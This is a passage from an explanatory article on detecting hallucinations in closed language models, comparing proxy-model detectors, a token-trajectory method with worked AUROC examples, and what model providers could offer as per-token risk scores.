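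The proxy method's classifiers also beat ReDeEP, which scored 0.73 to 0.75 on RAGTruth using the internals of the model that wrote the answer. This doesn't mean that a proxy is better than internal access, because ReDeEP combines just two scores, while the proxy method used 18 kinds of signal and was trained on thousands of labelled RAGTruth answers.

### Following the text from token to token

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, look at how a finished text moves from one token to the next. An open embedding model turns each token into a vector. They then fit two matrices that predict the next vector from the current one, one using correct answers and the other using hallucinated answers. If the matrix fitted to hallucinated answers predicts a new text better, the detector treats the text as a hallucination:

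score = √(Σ hₖ²) − √(Σ cₖ²)

Here hₖ is the prediction error of the hallucination matrix at step k, and cₖ is the error of the matrix for correct answers. Suppose a text has two steps, and the errors are 0.3 and 0.4 for the hallucination matrix and 0.6 and 0.8 for the correct-answer matrix. The score is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and a low score indicates a hallucination.

The method needs only one answer and no token probabilities, but it needs labelled answers to fit its matrices. On summaries from HaluEval, it reached a balanced accuracy of 80% with a small embedding model and 99% with one based on Llama-3. Accuracy improved with length for most embedding models. With the small model, AUROC rose from 0.88 for all summaries to 0.97 for those with at least 150 tokens.

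These results are probably weak evidence of how well the detector would find one false year in a biography. Each HaluEval summary has a single label, and a longer text gives the detector more evidence for choosing it. The score also sums errors over every token, so a single wrong date would change it little. HaluEval pairs each correct summary with a hallucinated one, and the detector may partly respond to differences in how the two sets were written.

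The method did much worse on individual sentences. On FELM, a set of sentences about subjects such as science and mathematics, its best balanced accuracy was 68.4%. GPT-4 scored 67.1% when asked to judge the sentences, but had a higher F1 (48 out of 100, compared with at most 45 for the method). The FELM test covered only 100 answers, and Wilson and Akrout report results for the cut-off that worked best on the test data, which a user couldn't know in advance.

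Their own test set contains just 32 biographies. They also report a small lead over SelfCheckGPT at finding sentences with errors in the GPT-3 biographies, scoring 82 to 85 out of 100 against 82. But the comparison seems to use one of SelfCheckGPT's weaker versions, because SelfCheckGPT scored considerably higher in the original tests by Manakul and colleagues.

### What a proxy can't know

A proxy model's hidden states reflect what the proxy has learned, rather than the closed model's internal state when it wrote the answer. If an open-weight model rereads its own answer after the same prompt, it computes the same hidden states as when it wrote the text, but another model computes different ones. For example, except through clues in the wording, a proxy can't recover whether the closed model strongly favored the year 1874 or gave 1871 almost the same probability.

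As a result, the proxy may flag a true statement as unfamiliar if the closed model learned Marrow's correct birth year from a book that wasn't in the proxy's training data. The proxy may also miss the error if both models learned the same wrong year. But a proxy that has learned the right year can catch an error that the closed model repeats in every sample.

A simple calculation shows why a more knowledgeable writer is harder to check. Suppose the proxy gives low risk scores to the true claims it recognizes, and similar high scores to false claims and to true claims it doesn't recognize. If u is the share of true claims that it doesn't recognize, then

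AUROC = 1 − u/2

If the proxy recognizes 40 of 50 true claims, u is 0.2 and AUROC is 0.90. If a better-informed model writes 50 true claims and the same proxy recognizes only 25, u rises to 0.5 and AUROC falls to 0.75. Real proxies won't follow this formula exactly, since they recognize some errors and misremember some facts, but the formula matches the direction of the trend that Obeso and colleagues found.

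Web search widens the difference in knowledge between the closed model and the proxy. If the closed model looked up Marrow's birth year before answering, the proxy would have to judge a fact that may have been in neither model's training data. It would then be better to give the proxy the retrieved page and have it check whether the page supports the answer.

### What the provider could do

The provider of a closed model has access to its hidden states, full reasoning and token probabilities. It could run a linear probe as the model writes and return a hallucination risk score for each token, much as OpenAI already returns log-probabilities for some models. Users would see where the risk is high without seeing the hidden states or the reasoning.

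A detector could also look for signs of doubt in the model's reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that passages in which a model explores alternatives or backtracks help it state its confidence accurately, so they might help a detector too. But outsiders see at most a summary of a closed model's reasoning, which may leave those passages out.

No provider seems to have published results for a hallucination detector running on a closed model that it offers to the public. Anthropic's 2022 study of self-evaluation used the company's own models, but for research, not as a user feature. Goodfire's system for correcting false entities ran on Gemma, an open-weight model. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intend, using systems that raise alerts. Detecting hallucinations is a different task, but OpenAI's monitoring shows that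 a provider can run automated checks on a model in public use.

If the provider returned a risk score with every answer, outsiders could label a set of answers as correct or hallucinated and compute such a detector's AUROC themselves. They still couldn't tell whether the score came from the model's hidden states or from something simpler, such as the subject of the question. They also couldn't tell whether the detector had been trained on their test questions.

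If the provider used the detector only to withhold or rewrite answers, outsiders couldn't measure even the detector's error rate. Someone who received "I don't know" couldn't tell whether the model had written it or the detector had blocked a different answer, or whether the blocked answer was right. Obeso and colleagues could measure how many correct answers their probe removed because they had the answers both with and without it, but for a closed model only the provider has both sets.
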